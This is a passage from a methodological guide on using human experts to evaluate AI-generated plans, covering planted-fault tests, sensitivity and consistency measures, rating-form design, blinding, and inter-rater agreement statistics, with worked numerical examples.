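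These experts checked assessments of videos, so the rates might be quite different for plans. The researchers also removed any planted error that an expert could find only with outside knowledge. That was fair to the raters, but it excluded errors involving hidden constraints, which evaluators most need specialists to find.

One of the videos contained a real mistake that experts without such knowledge missed. The narrator said that a cell copies its DNA in the first stage of division, but it does so earlier. The AI flagged this, while all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. Their teaching experience qualified them to judge the teaching but not the biology, and one commented that he or she lacked the knowledge to judge the explanation.

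An evaluator could adapt the method to plans as follows:

1. Collect plans that work, preferably ones that have succeeded in a simulator. If nobody has checked them, a rater who rejects a supposedly sound plan may have found a real fault.
2. Plant one fault in about half of the plans. Copy the kinds of fault that models make, including plenty of missing steps, since most of the failures in *MA-Bench* were omissions. Include some faults that only someone with knowledge of the field could find.
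3. Run the altered plans to make sure that they now fail, or ask a specialist who won't be one of the raters to confirm it. Reword a few sentences in the sound plans too, so that signs of editing don't give the faults away.
4. Tell the raters that some plans may contain mistakes, but not how many. For each plan, ask for a verdict, the location of any fault, and how confident they are.
5. Count a fault as caught only if the rater identifies it. Count a false alarm whenever a rater rejects a sound plan.
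6. Compare each rater with a pass mark set in advance, and test them again later with new plans.

The fifth step is stricter than the method in *EduPanel*, where an expert could get credit for catching an error even if they disagreed for the wrong reason. An expert who rejects a rescue plan for its poor grammar shouldn't get credit for noticing that a bridge is missing.

A small test can identify a rater who misses almost everything, but it can't separate raters who are close in skill. If a rater catches 9 of 20 planted faults, the measured rate is 45%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 66%.

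Passing a test with planted faults doesn't guarantee that a rater will do as well in ordinary work. Raters may look harder than usual if they suspect a test or have been told to imagine that the plan has already failed. The test also includes only faults that the evaluator thought of, and the most dangerous fault in a real plan may not be among them.

### Measuring sensitivity

A rater who rejects every plan catches every faulty plan but also rejects every correct one. Evaluators therefore need to consider the catch rate and the false-alarm rate together, and a common measure that combines them is the sensitivity index d′ ("d prime").

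Suppose that each plan makes a rater suspicious to some degree, and the rater rejects it if the suspicion passes a certain threshold. Faulty plans arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap. The index d′ is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here, z turns a percentage into a position on the normal, or bell-shaped, curve. For 50% it is 0, and for lower percentages it is negative. The rates reported by Dong and colleagues give:

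- z(44%) = −0.15
- z(10%) = −1.28
- d′ = −0.15 − (−1.28) = 1.13

A rater who guesses at random has a d′ of about 0, because their hit rate and false-alarm rate are about the same. Someone who catches 70% of faults with 27% false alarms has a d′ of 1.14, almost the same as the experts in *EduPanel*. That person tells good from bad about as well as the experts do but objects much more readily. An evaluator might prefer such a rater for a hospital evacuation plan, since a needless second look does little harm compared with a missed fault.

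The calculation assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for faulty and correct items. It also treats 12 people as one rater with one threshold, which tends to understate d′ if some object more readily than others. These assumptions seem reasonable here. If they hold, a d′ of 1.13 implies that a randomly chosen error will arouse more suspicion than a randomly chosen correct score about 79% of the time. Dong and colleagues measured this percentage directly from the full range of agreement ratings and got 77%.

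A rater's d′ depends partly on which faults the test contains. In *EduPanel*, at the same false-alarm rate, d′ was about 0.73 for two-point changes and 1.41 for four-point changes. A candidate could therefore look about twice as skilled on an easier test, so evaluators should compare raters only on the same plans. If a rater catches every fault or raises no false alarms, z is infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total before calculating the rates.

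In the invented set of 100 repair plans, 60 work and 40 fail. A rater with the rates from *EduPanel* (d′ = 1.13) would reject about 18 of the failing plans and 6 of the working ones. The review would raise the share of working plans from 60% to 71%, but about 22 of the 76 remaining plans would still fail.

More raters could help. If three such people reviewed each plan and any one of them could reject it, they would catch 82% of the failing plans and reject 27% of the working ones. About 86% of the approved plans would then work. But this assumes their mistakes are independent, and people with the same training often miss the same errors. If each of 12 raters independently had a 56% chance of missing an error, all 12 would miss it about once in 1,000 times. The 12 teachers who accepted the mistake about DNA may have missed it because few of them knew the biology. Adding one biologist would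 probably have helped more than adding 12 more teachers.

### Measuring consistency without known answers

Evaluators who have no plans with known faults or results can still test whether a rater is consistent. This matters because inconsistency makes judgments less accurate. In a study that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality test results. The researcher built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the results and used it on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The models used the clinicians' own methods but applied them the same way every time.

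Weiss and Shanteau, in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), argued that an expert must be able to tell different cases apart and treat similar cases alike. Their Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio measures both abilities together by dividing a rater's discrimination by the rater's inconsistency. To calculate it, an evaluator has each rater score the same plans at least twice.

Suppose three raters each score four plans twice on a scale from 1 to 10. A simulator has ranked the plans from worst to best, but the ratio does not use that ranking.

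| Plan | Ana's scores | Ben's scores | Cara's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (worst) | 2, 3 | 3, 7 | 8, 9 |
| 2 | 4, 5 | 4, 6 | 6, 7 |
| 3 | 6, 7 | 6, 6 | 4, 5 |
| 4 (best) | 8, 9 | 8, 4 | 2, 3 |

Ana's average scores for the four plans are 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5, and her overall average is 5.5. The squared distances of the plan averages from 5.5 add up to 20. Multiplying that sum by the two scores per plan and dividing by three, one less than the number of plans, gives her discrimination, 13.3.

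Ana's inconsistency comes from the differences between her two scores for the same plan. Each score is 0.5 from that plan's average, so the squares of the eight distances add up to 2. Dividing by four, the number of repeat scores, gives 0.5. Her ratio is 13.3 ÷ 0.5, or about 27.

Ben's ratio is 0.15. His scores for the same plan vary more than his averages for different plans do, so an evaluator learns almost nothing from them. Cara's ratio is 27, the same as Ana's, although Cara ranked the plans backwards. She might be consistently rewarding length or confident prose. A low ratio is a good reason to drop a rater, but a high ratio doesn't show that the rater is right.

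The evidence from real raters is mixed. *Empirical assessment of expertise* reports two studies in which the ratio distinguished experts from non-experts. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins had qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rate the risk in descriptions of flights in various weather. The three groups' ratios didn't differ significantly, and the ratio was unrelated to flight experience. Without a record of which flights would have ended badly, it is hard to tell whether the ratio failed to detect the pilots' skill or whether flight experience doesn't teach people to judge weather from a written description.

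An evaluator who uses the ratio on plans also has to keep raters from remembering their first scores. A rater who recalls giving a plan a 4 last month may give it a 4 again without reassessing it, which raises the ratio. Leaving a few weeks between sessions, changing the order of the plans and mixing in new ones all help, but memorable plans are still a problem.

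## Designing the rating form and the rating session

A skilled rater can still give a misleading score if the evaluator asks the wrong question or leaves out the facts needed to answer it. Most choices about the form and the session are tradeoffs between the raters' time and the risk of a particular kind of mistake.

### One overall score or separate questions

A single score is easy to collect and average, but it hides how the rater weighed one quality against another. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo investigated what goes into such scores in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). One group of crowd workers scored language models' answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. Another group checked the same answers for ten kinds of error, marking yes or no for each. The tasks included news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, of which the how-to guides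 are closest to plans. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. That weighting would be dangerous for outage plans, because an engineer who gets no plan will look for one elsewhere, but an engineer who gets a plan with a wrong command may run that command.

In an invented example, an online shop's checkout fails at busy times, and a language model proposes this plan:

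1. Confirm in the logs that the payment service is running out of database connections.
2. Post a notice for customers.
3. Raise the service's connection limit from 50 to 200.
4. Restart the service one server at a time.
5. Make a test purchase.
6. Watch the error rate for 30 minutes, then close the incident.

An evaluator asks an engineer, "How good is this plan, 1 to 7?" The engineer gives it a 6 because the steps are clear and it ends with a test. She then answers six yes/no questions.

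| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the suspected cause fit the logs? | Yes |
| Can the on-call engineer carry out every step? | Yes |
| Will the steps work in this order? | Yes |
| Does the plan include a test that the checkout works again? | Yes |
| Does it include a way to undo each change that makes things worse? | **No** |
| Will customers' orders stay intact? | Yes |

The plan has no rollback step. If 200 connections overload a database that other services share, someone will have to work out under pressure how to reverse the change. The engineer overlooked the omission at first because nothing written in the plan was wrong.

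Adding up the answers would hide the problem again, because a plan that passes five of six questions scores 83%, about as good as 6 out of 7. The evaluator should decide in advance which questions a plan must pass, whatever its total.

Separate questions make it easier to see where raters disagree. *Idea2Plan*, for example, uses yes/no rubrics for research plans. But separate questions take longer to answer and cover only what their author thought of, so the form should end with an open question about anything else that could go wrong.

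Raters may not judge each quality separately, even when the form asks about each one in its own question. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written for a different request, which made them irrelevant but no less true. Raters still marked them down for factual errors and self-contradiction, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that a bad first impression affected how raters answered the other questions, which psychologists call a halo effect. They suggest precise instructions, several examples and trained raters. Asking raters to point to each fault should also help, because they can't do that from a vague impression alone.

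### Length, fluency and tone

Hosking and colleagues also told models to answer either assertively or cautiously, and hid this instruction from the raters. The instruction might have changed the number of real errors, so the researchers checked a sample of answers themselves. Crowd workers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found, and the shortfall was larger for assertive answers than for cautious ones. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores, at 0.68, although this may be because good answers sound more assured.

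Style is sometimes evidence of accuracy. In the study, answers written in complex language contained fewer factual errors, so a rater would have had some reason to trust them more.

Length can also mislead raters because a longer plan covers more topics. A rater looking for a step about backups is more likely to find one, even if that step is useless. A longer plan also has more statements that could be false. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer such statements.

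An evaluator can measure these effects by rewriting a plan in several styles without changing any step. One version might be long, another blunt and a third full of hedges. If enough raters score each version, and each rater sees only one, any clear difference between the average scores comes from style. This requires more ratings, but that is better than choosing a model because it sounds confident.

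### Plausible but wrong plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an assistant built on GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. The assistant wrote plans for six everyday tasks and carried them out in a simulation. The researchers judged three of the plans flawed and three sound, and asked users whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome.

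About half of the users couldn't edit the plans. The table gives the results for these users. One group of them could correct the assistant's actions as it carried out the plan, and the other could not.

| Task | Plan | Users who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 80–89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79–89% | 72–78% |
| TV repair booking | Flawed | 90–97% | 42–44% |
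| Alarm | Sound | 94–97% | 89–95% |
| Flights | Sound | 84–87% | 91–98% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6–23% |

On average, users trusted about 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the sound ones, which gives a d′ of about 0. The flawed plans were all for tasks that people considered riskier, which should have made users more suspicious of them.

The credit card plan was flawed but usually worked, so users who trusted it were usually right about the outcome. But users also trusted the currency plan, which never worked, and the trip plan, which usually failed because the assistant chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. He et al. suspect that the plans were convincing because they were laid out clearly and logically. One user wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement."

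Other users could edit the plans, but editing didn't make their trust more accurate. Their changes slightly improved the currency plan and made all three sound plans worse on average. One participant said, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

### Questions that make raters look harder

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether extra questions help people notice errors. They gave 214 participants five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews or reorganizing meeting minutes. Each task came with a plan and a draft that GPT-4o had written in advance. Three of the plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps) that carried over into the draft.

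Participants first judged how ready the work was. They then answered the questions for their group, judged the work again and wrote feedback. There were four groups:

- The control group (60 people) got no extra questions.
- The assumptions group (45) chose at least one step and identified what the AI had taken for granted.
- The what-if group (50) chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
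- The last group (59) answered the assumptions questions and then the what-if questions.

The researchers measured overreliance as the share of faulty work that participants accepted. It was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008) but fairly small, with an effect size of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. No other pair of groups differed significantly. The experiment suggests that questions about assumptions work better than what-if questions, but it doesn't establish that they work better than no questions. Some participants dropped out, and the assumptions group ended up the smallest, so its remaining members may have been unusually patient.

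A further analysis, adjusted for the tasks and for participants' traits, makes the result harder to interpret. Its accuracy estimates were 33% for the assumptions group, 42% for the group given both sets of questions, 52% for the control group and 58% for the what-if group. This order is the reverse of the main results, where the assumptions group was the most accurate, yet Ghosh and colleagues describe the two analyses as consistent. The difference between faulty and error-free tasks also reversed, so the adjusted analysis may have counted wrong answers as right. If so, it would support the main finding, but the researchers don't give this explanation.

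One paper concludes that people found the what-if questions more helpful than the assumptions questions, but the difference in ratings wasn't significant. The group that answered both sets gave the highest helpfulness ratings, although its overreliance wasn't significantly lower than any other group's. In separate interviews, 12 people tried both kinds of question. Six preferred the assumptions questions and four preferred the what-if questions. Evaluators should test a form by how many faults raters find in the plans when they use it, because the form raters like best may not help them most.

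Asking raters what a step assumes takes little effort, so it is worth trying. For a step that raises the connection limit, an evaluator could ask, "What must be true for this to work?" An engineer might answer that the database must be able to handle 200 connections, and then check whether it can.

### Absolute scores or pairwise comparison

If a harsh rater scores one model's plans and a lenient rater scores another's, the second model will look better than it is. Pairwise comparison avoids this problem because each rater chooses the better of two plans. But the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten plans to 4,950 for a hundred, although evaluators can compare just a sample. Comparisons also help evaluators choose between models but not decide whether to carry out a particular plan, since both plans in a pair may be bad.

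Hosking and colleagues showed raters two answers side by side but had them score each one separately, because earlier research had found that raters agreed most when they saw several answers together and scored each one. A weak plan may look better beside a terrible one, so the researchers paired each answer in turn with one from each of four other sources and averaged the scores.

### Anchored or bare scales

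On a scale from 1 to 5 with no descriptions, one rater's 3 may be another's 4. An anchored scale reduces this problem by describing what each number means. In a study by He and colleagues, the researchers themselves scored plans on an anchored scale, using a correct sequence of actions as a reference. The table combines some of the scale's levels and gives the share of plans at those levels that produced a correct result.

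| Score | Meaning | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Leaves out a requirement or breaks the format rules | 1.8% |
| 3–4 | Covers the requirements but has a wrong action, or a wrong or missing detail | 59% |
| 5 | Covers every requirement with all the details | 66.7% |

The scale identified plans that almost always failed, but separated the top two bands much less well. Many of the failures in the top band happened because the assistant chose an invalid action or entered the wrong details, not because of the plan. There were only six tasks, so differences between them may also explain part of the pattern.

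Anchors take time to write, and whoever writes them must already know how plans go wrong. Some plans won't fit any level well. On this scale, for example, a nearly perfect plan that left out one small requirement would score 1, the same as a useless plan.

### What the raters see

Raters should get the original request, the relevant records, the constraints and any rules that affect how the plan will run. The currency plan in *Plan-Then-Execute* failed because it put two transactions in one step when the assistant could take only one action per step. A rater who didn't know that rule would have had little reason to object to the plan.

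Including more evidence gives raters more to read, but if they have to guess the facts, the evaluator can't tell whether they missed a fault or had no way of finding it.

The model's own explanation is a poor substitute for these documents. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which explanations failed to reduce overreliance and sometimes made people more confident in the system. If users will normally see an explanation with the plan, the evaluator can collect a first rating without it, then show it and see whether the scores change.

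### Blinding

Blinding means hiding who or what wrote a plan. It prevents raters from marking a plan up or down because they like or distrust AI. Removing names is often not enough, because the layout or style may reveal the source.

*Modification and Validation of the System Causability Scale Using AI-Based Therapeutic Recommendations* (2024) compared ChatGPT-4's cancer treatment recommendations with those of tumor boards, meetings of specialists who decide on treatment together. The study used the same layout for both so that raters could judge them blind. But the four doctors who rated the recommendations had also helped refine the model's instructions, so they might have recognized its answers anyway.

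Putting plans into a common layout takes time and can remove real differences between them. If an editor tidies a confusing evacuation plan, the raters won't see that rescuers could misread it. Evaluators can have separate raters judge the original version for clarity. They should also ask raters to guess each plan's source at the end, because the blinding has failed if raters guess correctly much more often than chance.

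### Order and time

Raters may get tired, or become stricter after seeing a bad plan. Giving each rater the plans in a different random order keeps these changes from favoring one model, though it makes individual scores noisier. The order of forms matters too. The German doctors rated the same recommendations with the original scale first and a modified version two weeks later. They agreed more closely the second time, but rereading the recommendations may have helped as much as the new wording.

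Raters should read the request and records for each case before they see the plan. In the interviews by Ghosh and colleagues, seven of the 12 participants opened the source document only after seeing the AI's plan and draft. A rater who first lists the steps that any good plan would need is more likely to notice a missing one, though this takes a few extra minutes per case.

Hurried raters are likely to judge what they can see quickly, such as fluency, instead of checking facts. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), doctors took a median of about ten minutes to rate one summary of a patient's notes, including the time to read the notes. At that speed, three raters who each score the same 100 plans would need 50 hours in total. An evaluator without that much rater time would do better to have fewer plans rated carefully. Recording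 the time spent on each plan also shows who rushed.

### Validating a form

The form those doctors used, the PDSQI-9, is a good example of how to validate a rating form, although it rates summaries instead of plans. Nine experts, including doctors, software developers and data scientists, started from an existing form for notes written by people. They removed two items and added two, one on citations and one on stigmatizing language. The form has nine items, including accuracy, thoroughness, usefulness and brevity. Three senior doctors tested it until they agreed on the definitions and scoring instructions.

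The researchers then had three language models summarize the notes of 200 patients. They told the models to make mistakes in some summaries, such as omitting or inventing facts, so that quality would vary widely. Seven doctors trained on shared examples and completed 779 evaluations.

The doctors' scores were consistent, with a reliability of 0.867 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That figure applies to the average of several raters, so a single doctor's score would be less reliable. Including very bad summaries probably also raised the figure, because raters agree more easily when the summaries differ widely in quality.

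The researchers also checked whether scores varied as expected. Summaries of longer notes scored lower for thoroughness, organization and brevity. The best summaries, which came from GPT-4o with error-free instructions, scored higher than the worst, which came from two weaker models that had been told to make mistakes. This was an easy test, because a doctor could have told many of them apart by their writing alone. A harder test would include an otherwise excellent summary with one dangerous omission.

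Scores on the nine items also tended to rise and fall together, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.879 out of a maximum of 1. Researchers usually take this as evidence that the items measure related qualities, but a halo effect would produce the same pattern. None of the validation tests compared the scores with what happened to patients whose doctors relied on the summaries.

### Good reliability without evidence of correctness

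The original scale in the German study was the System Causability Scale, designed to measure how well people understand an AI system's explanations. Raters score each of its ten items from 1 to 5. One item is "I did not need support to understand the explanations." The researchers rewrote nine of the items to suit treatment recommendations and tested both versions on recommendations for 40 invented patients.

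Agreement between raters was high, with pooled values from 0.74 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the researchers counted two scores as agreeing if they were no more than a point apart, so a 3 for "neutral" matched a 4 for "agree." Even perfect agreement wouldn't have shown that the recommendations were right, because the patients were fictional and nobody could find out whether the treatments would have helped them.

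One of the ten items on the modified scale is whether a recommendation follows current guidelines, which is closer to correctness. But the final score is the total divided by 50, so a recommendation that scored 1 on that item and 5 on the other nine would still get 0.92.

In *Modification and Validation of the System Causability Scale Using AI-Based Therapeutic Recommendations*, a tumor board averaged 0.992 and ChatGPT-4 averaged 0.897. The researchers also designed the CONCORDIA trial to test whether ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could match the board on 110 further invented cases. After reviewing the earlier ratings, they decided that a model could score up to 0.15 below the board and still count as no worse. A model that ignored the guidelines in every case but scored full marks on the other items would fall within that limit.

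## Calculating how far raters agree

The German doctors' agreement looked high partly because the researchers counted a rating of 3 as matching a 4. Every agreement figure depends on choices like that, and two widely used statistics can give very different values for the same ratings.

### Two experts and 100 plans

Suppose two experts, working separately, each accept or reject the 100 invented repair plans.

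| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| A rejects | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If two experts give the same verdict on 80 of 100 plans, their percentage agreement is 80%. Evaluators should always report this figure because it is easy to understand. Its weakness is that two experts who accept most plans will often agree even if neither reads them.

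Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Chance agreement is how often the experts would agree if each kept the same acceptance rate but gave verdicts at random. With acceptance rates of 80%, both would accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of plans and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. The observed agreement is 80%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

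Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement. For two categories, the estimate is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the share of all verdicts that are acceptances. Here it is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so AC1 is (0.80 − 0.32) ÷ (1 − 0.32), or about 0.71. For more categories, *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* multiplies each category's share by one minus that share, adds the results and divides the total by the number of categories minus one.

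Kappa is 0.375 and AC1 is 0.71 only because they estimate chance agreement differently. When both experts accept the same share of plans, the two estimates add up to 1. Both are 0.5 if that share is half. As the share moves away from half in either direction, kappa's estimate rises towards 1 and AC1's falls towards 0.

In *Idea2Plan*, two annotators separately answered the yes/no rubric questions for 30 research plans, and a third settled their disagreements. Huang and colleagues report 88.4% agreement and a kappa of 0.768, which implies a chance agreement of about 50% and so a nearly even split between yes and no answers. AC1 would also have been about 0.77. If the ratings of the two experts in the table had been as evenly split, their 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60 instead of 0.375. Agreement was also easier in *Idea2Plan* because the annotators judged whether a plan contained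 something, such as a particular measurement, and not whether the plan would work.

### Choosing between kappa and AC1

Statisticians call kappa's drop on lopsided ratings the kappa paradox. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* found it in diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder, on which four pairs of raters agreed 88% to 100% of the time. One pair had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, argue for AC1 using three evaluators' ratings of 57 clinical trials.

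AC1 also has a weakness, because it can be high when raters agree only by chance. If two raters each accept 95% of plans at random, without reading them, they will agree on about 90% of the plans. Their kappa will be about 0, as it should be, but their AC1 will be about 0.90.

There is also a good argument that a low kappa is appropriate for the two-expert table. Evaluators hire experts mainly to catch bad plans, and expert B rejected only 10 of the 20 plans that expert A rejected. Publishing the whole table shows this, which the figures of 80% and 0.71 do not, and lets readers calculate whichever statistic they prefer.

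Verbal labels cause further confusion. On Landis and Koch's scale for kappa, 0.565 is "moderate" and 0.757 is "substantial". *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* applies that scale to both statistics, so agreement on the same diagnoses moves up a category when the statistic changes. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* rejects this practice because kappa and AC1 values aren't comparable.

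Small samples make all these figures uncertain. Even with 100 plans, the 95% confidence interval for the experts' kappa runs from about 0.15 to 0.60. If both experts accept every plan, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

### Why agreement doesn't show who is right

As before, 60 of the 100 plans work and 40 fail. The two experts agreed in accepting 70 plans, so at least 10 of those must fail. At best, only 10 do, and each expert is right about 80 plans. At worst, the 70 include all 40 failing plans, and every plan that either expert rejected would have worked. Each expert is then right about only 40 plans, while someone who approved every plan without reading it would be right about 60. Agreement, kappa and AC1 are the same in both cases.

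In practice too, the raters who agree most can differ in accuracy. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, asked three management academics to classify 15 invented business problems and find the ambiguities planted in them. The pair with the highest kappa, 0.80, consisted of the most accurate academic (93%) and the least accurate (80%). That difference is about two problems, so it could easily be luck, but nobody could have told from the kappas which of the three was the most accurate.

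*Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues, 2026) compares two doctors with three language models as judges of AI-written case histories of trauma patients. The researchers measured agreement with AC1, and with AC2, its version for ordered scores, because nearly every answer to some questions was the same. For the histories written from the least information, agreement on clarity was 0.99 among the three models and 0.75 when the doctors were included. The models agreed with one another much more than with the doctors, and the researchers conclude that agreement alone isn't evidence that a text follows its specification.

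Agreement also depends on what people are rating. The same two doctors judged whether each history described the patient's unhelpful ways of coping. Their agreement was 0.95 when the model had received a detailed specification of the patient's psychology, and 0.36 when it had received only basic facts such as age and type of trauma. An agreement figure from clear, detailed plans may therefore not hold for vague ones, even with the same raters and form.

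### Scores on a scale

Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 as seriously as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps more heavily:

weighted kappa = 1 − (weighted observed disagreement ÷ weighted chance disagreement)

Suppose two pairs of engineers score 100 plans as 1 (reject), 2 (needs changes) or 3 (accept). The engineers in each pair agree on 80 plans, and every engineer gives 35 ones, 30 twos and 35 threes. When they disagree, one pair's scores always differ by one point and the other pair's always differ by two.

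| Statistic | Gaps of one point | Gaps of two points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kappa | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Weighted by the gap | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Weighted by the gap squared | 0.86 | 0.43 |

The evaluator chooses the weights, so a report should state them. Gwet's AC2 can take weights, as weighted kappa does, and Oren and colleagues had to choose some. *Similarity corpus on microbial transcriptional regulation* nevertheless lists not needing arbitrary weights as an advantage of Gwet's coefficient over weighted kappa.

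The intraclass correlation suits numerical scores from two or more raters. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the plans:

intraclass correlation = variance between plans ÷ (variance between plans + variance between raters + remaining variance)

This version measures absolute agreement. Leaving out the variance between raters gives a version that measures consistency. Suppose expert A scores four plans 2, 3, 4 and 5, and expert B scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. Consistency is a perfect 1.00, but absolute agreement is 0.77. Consistency is enough for ranking the plans. But if a plan needs at least a 3 to pass, A passes three plans and B passes two, so the evaluator needs absolute agreement.

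Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, advise calculating both consistency and absolute agreement, along with a simpler version that ignores which rater gave which score. Nearly equal values suggest that no rater is systematically harsh or lenient, while consistency well above absolute agreement suggests that at least one is.

An intraclass correlation of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used, because the versions differ so much. According to *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function*, Koo and Li recommend that researchers report the statistical model, whether the figure is for one rater or an average, whether it measures agreement or consistency, and a confidence interval. They classify values below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 as good, and above 0.9 as excellent. These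 cut-offs are conventions, and they are easier to reach when the sample includes some terrible plans.

### Several raters and missing ratings

Busy experts seldom all rate every plan. Krippendorff's alpha copes with gaps in the data, any number of raters, and categories or numbers. It has the same form as weighted kappa:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha estimates chance agreement from everyone's pooled ratings rather than from each rater's separately. For the two experts in the table it is 0.38, almost the same as kappa, so it is just as sensitive to most verdicts being the same. A customer-service panel discussed in a later section reached an alpha of 0.79.

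| Statistic | When to use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Always, beside another statistic | High whenever most verdicts are the same |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, unordered categories | Falls when verdicts are lopsided |
| Weighted kappa | Two raters, ordered scores | Depends on the weights |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more raters, lopsided categories | Can be high for inattentive raters |
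| Krippendorff's alpha | Many raters, missing ratings | Falls when verdicts are lopsided |
| Intraclass correlation | Two or more raters, numerical scores | Has several versions that give different values |

### How many raters to use

Averaging several people's scores cancels some of their random errors. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much this helps. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of the average of k raters is:

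k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For a single-rater reliability of 0.40:

| Raters | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.89 |

Going from one rater to three raises reliability by 0.27, but going from six to twelve raises it by only 0.09. For many evaluations, better instructions will cost less than six more experts. Unreliable ratings also make experts look worse at predicting results than they are, and the next section explains how to correct for that.

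The formula assumes that the raters are equally good and that their errors are independent. Averaging won't remove a bias they all share.

Readers need to know whether an agreement figure describes one rater or the average of several. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, 265 players of a rating game scored six items for accuracy. The intraclass correlation was 0.31 for a single player and 0.99 for the average of all 265. The 0.99 would mislead anyone planning to rely on one player's scores.

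### Sixteen managers

Ozturk Birim and colleagues also asked 16 practising managers to rate advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten invented business decisions. The managers scored the advice from 1 to 5 on how well it respected the stated constraints, how much they agreed with it, how well it was justified and how easy it was to act on.

The researchers compared the managers in pairs using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two people rank items in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. The average correlation over all 120 pairs was 0.158. It would take about 22 such managers to reach a reliability of 0.80 according to the Spearman-Brown formula, which is only approximate for rank correlations.

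The managers liked almost everything, giving an average score of 4.58 out of 5. When nearly every score is a 4 or a 5, small differences in mood or strictness can change the whole ranking. The correlation may therefore be low because the managers disagreed about which advice was best, even though they largely agreed that it was good. A correlation alone can't show whether this happened, so researchers should also report how often the scores were close.

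The study also used the managers to check an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose scores correlated at 0.715 with the managers' average. The researchers compare this with the correlation of 0.158 between managers and conclude that the judge agrees with the consensus better than the managers agree with one another. The comparison favours the judge, because an average of 16 people's scores is much steadier than one person's. If every pair of managers had correlated at 0.158, one manager would have correlated at about 0.34 with the average of the other 15. The judge still does better than that, but by a smaller margin. It was also about a point harsher than the managers on average, so it would need a different pass mark.

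### Agreement on models and on single plans

Experts can agree closely about which model plans best and much less about any particular plan. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) tested ten models on planning chemistry experiments. Each model had to work out which of 20 mechanisms explained a simulated reaction, choosing a new experiment in each round. Two researchers with chemistry expertise then scored 60 written explanations of the models' reasoning, six per model, on a scale of 0 to 2. They scored predictive reasoning (whether the model said how the result would differ under each rival mechanism) and experiment design (whether the proposed experiment tested that difference).

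| Quality | Correlation over ten model averages | Correlation over 60 explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive reasoning | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Experiment design | 0.60 | 0.73 |

For predictive reasoning, the experts ranked the models almost identically (0.94) but agreed less about single explanations (0.65). Agreement is usually higher for rankings because averaging a model's scores over six explanations cancels some of the experts' random errors. Someone choosing a model could rely on the higher figure, but the lower one is more relevant to deciding whether to run a particular experiment.

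For experiment design, the order reversed. The 0.60 is based on only ten models, so it is very imprecise (confidence interval −0.26 to 0.91). If several models designed experiments about equally well, tiny differences between their averages would also be enough to change the ranking. Averaging therefore doesn't guarantee better agreement, and evaluators should report the figure for whichever unit the decision concerns.

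The two experts were also colleagues from the researchers' laboratory. They worked separately and didn't know which model had written what, but people who train together may share standards that other chemists don't.

### Experts scored against their own votes

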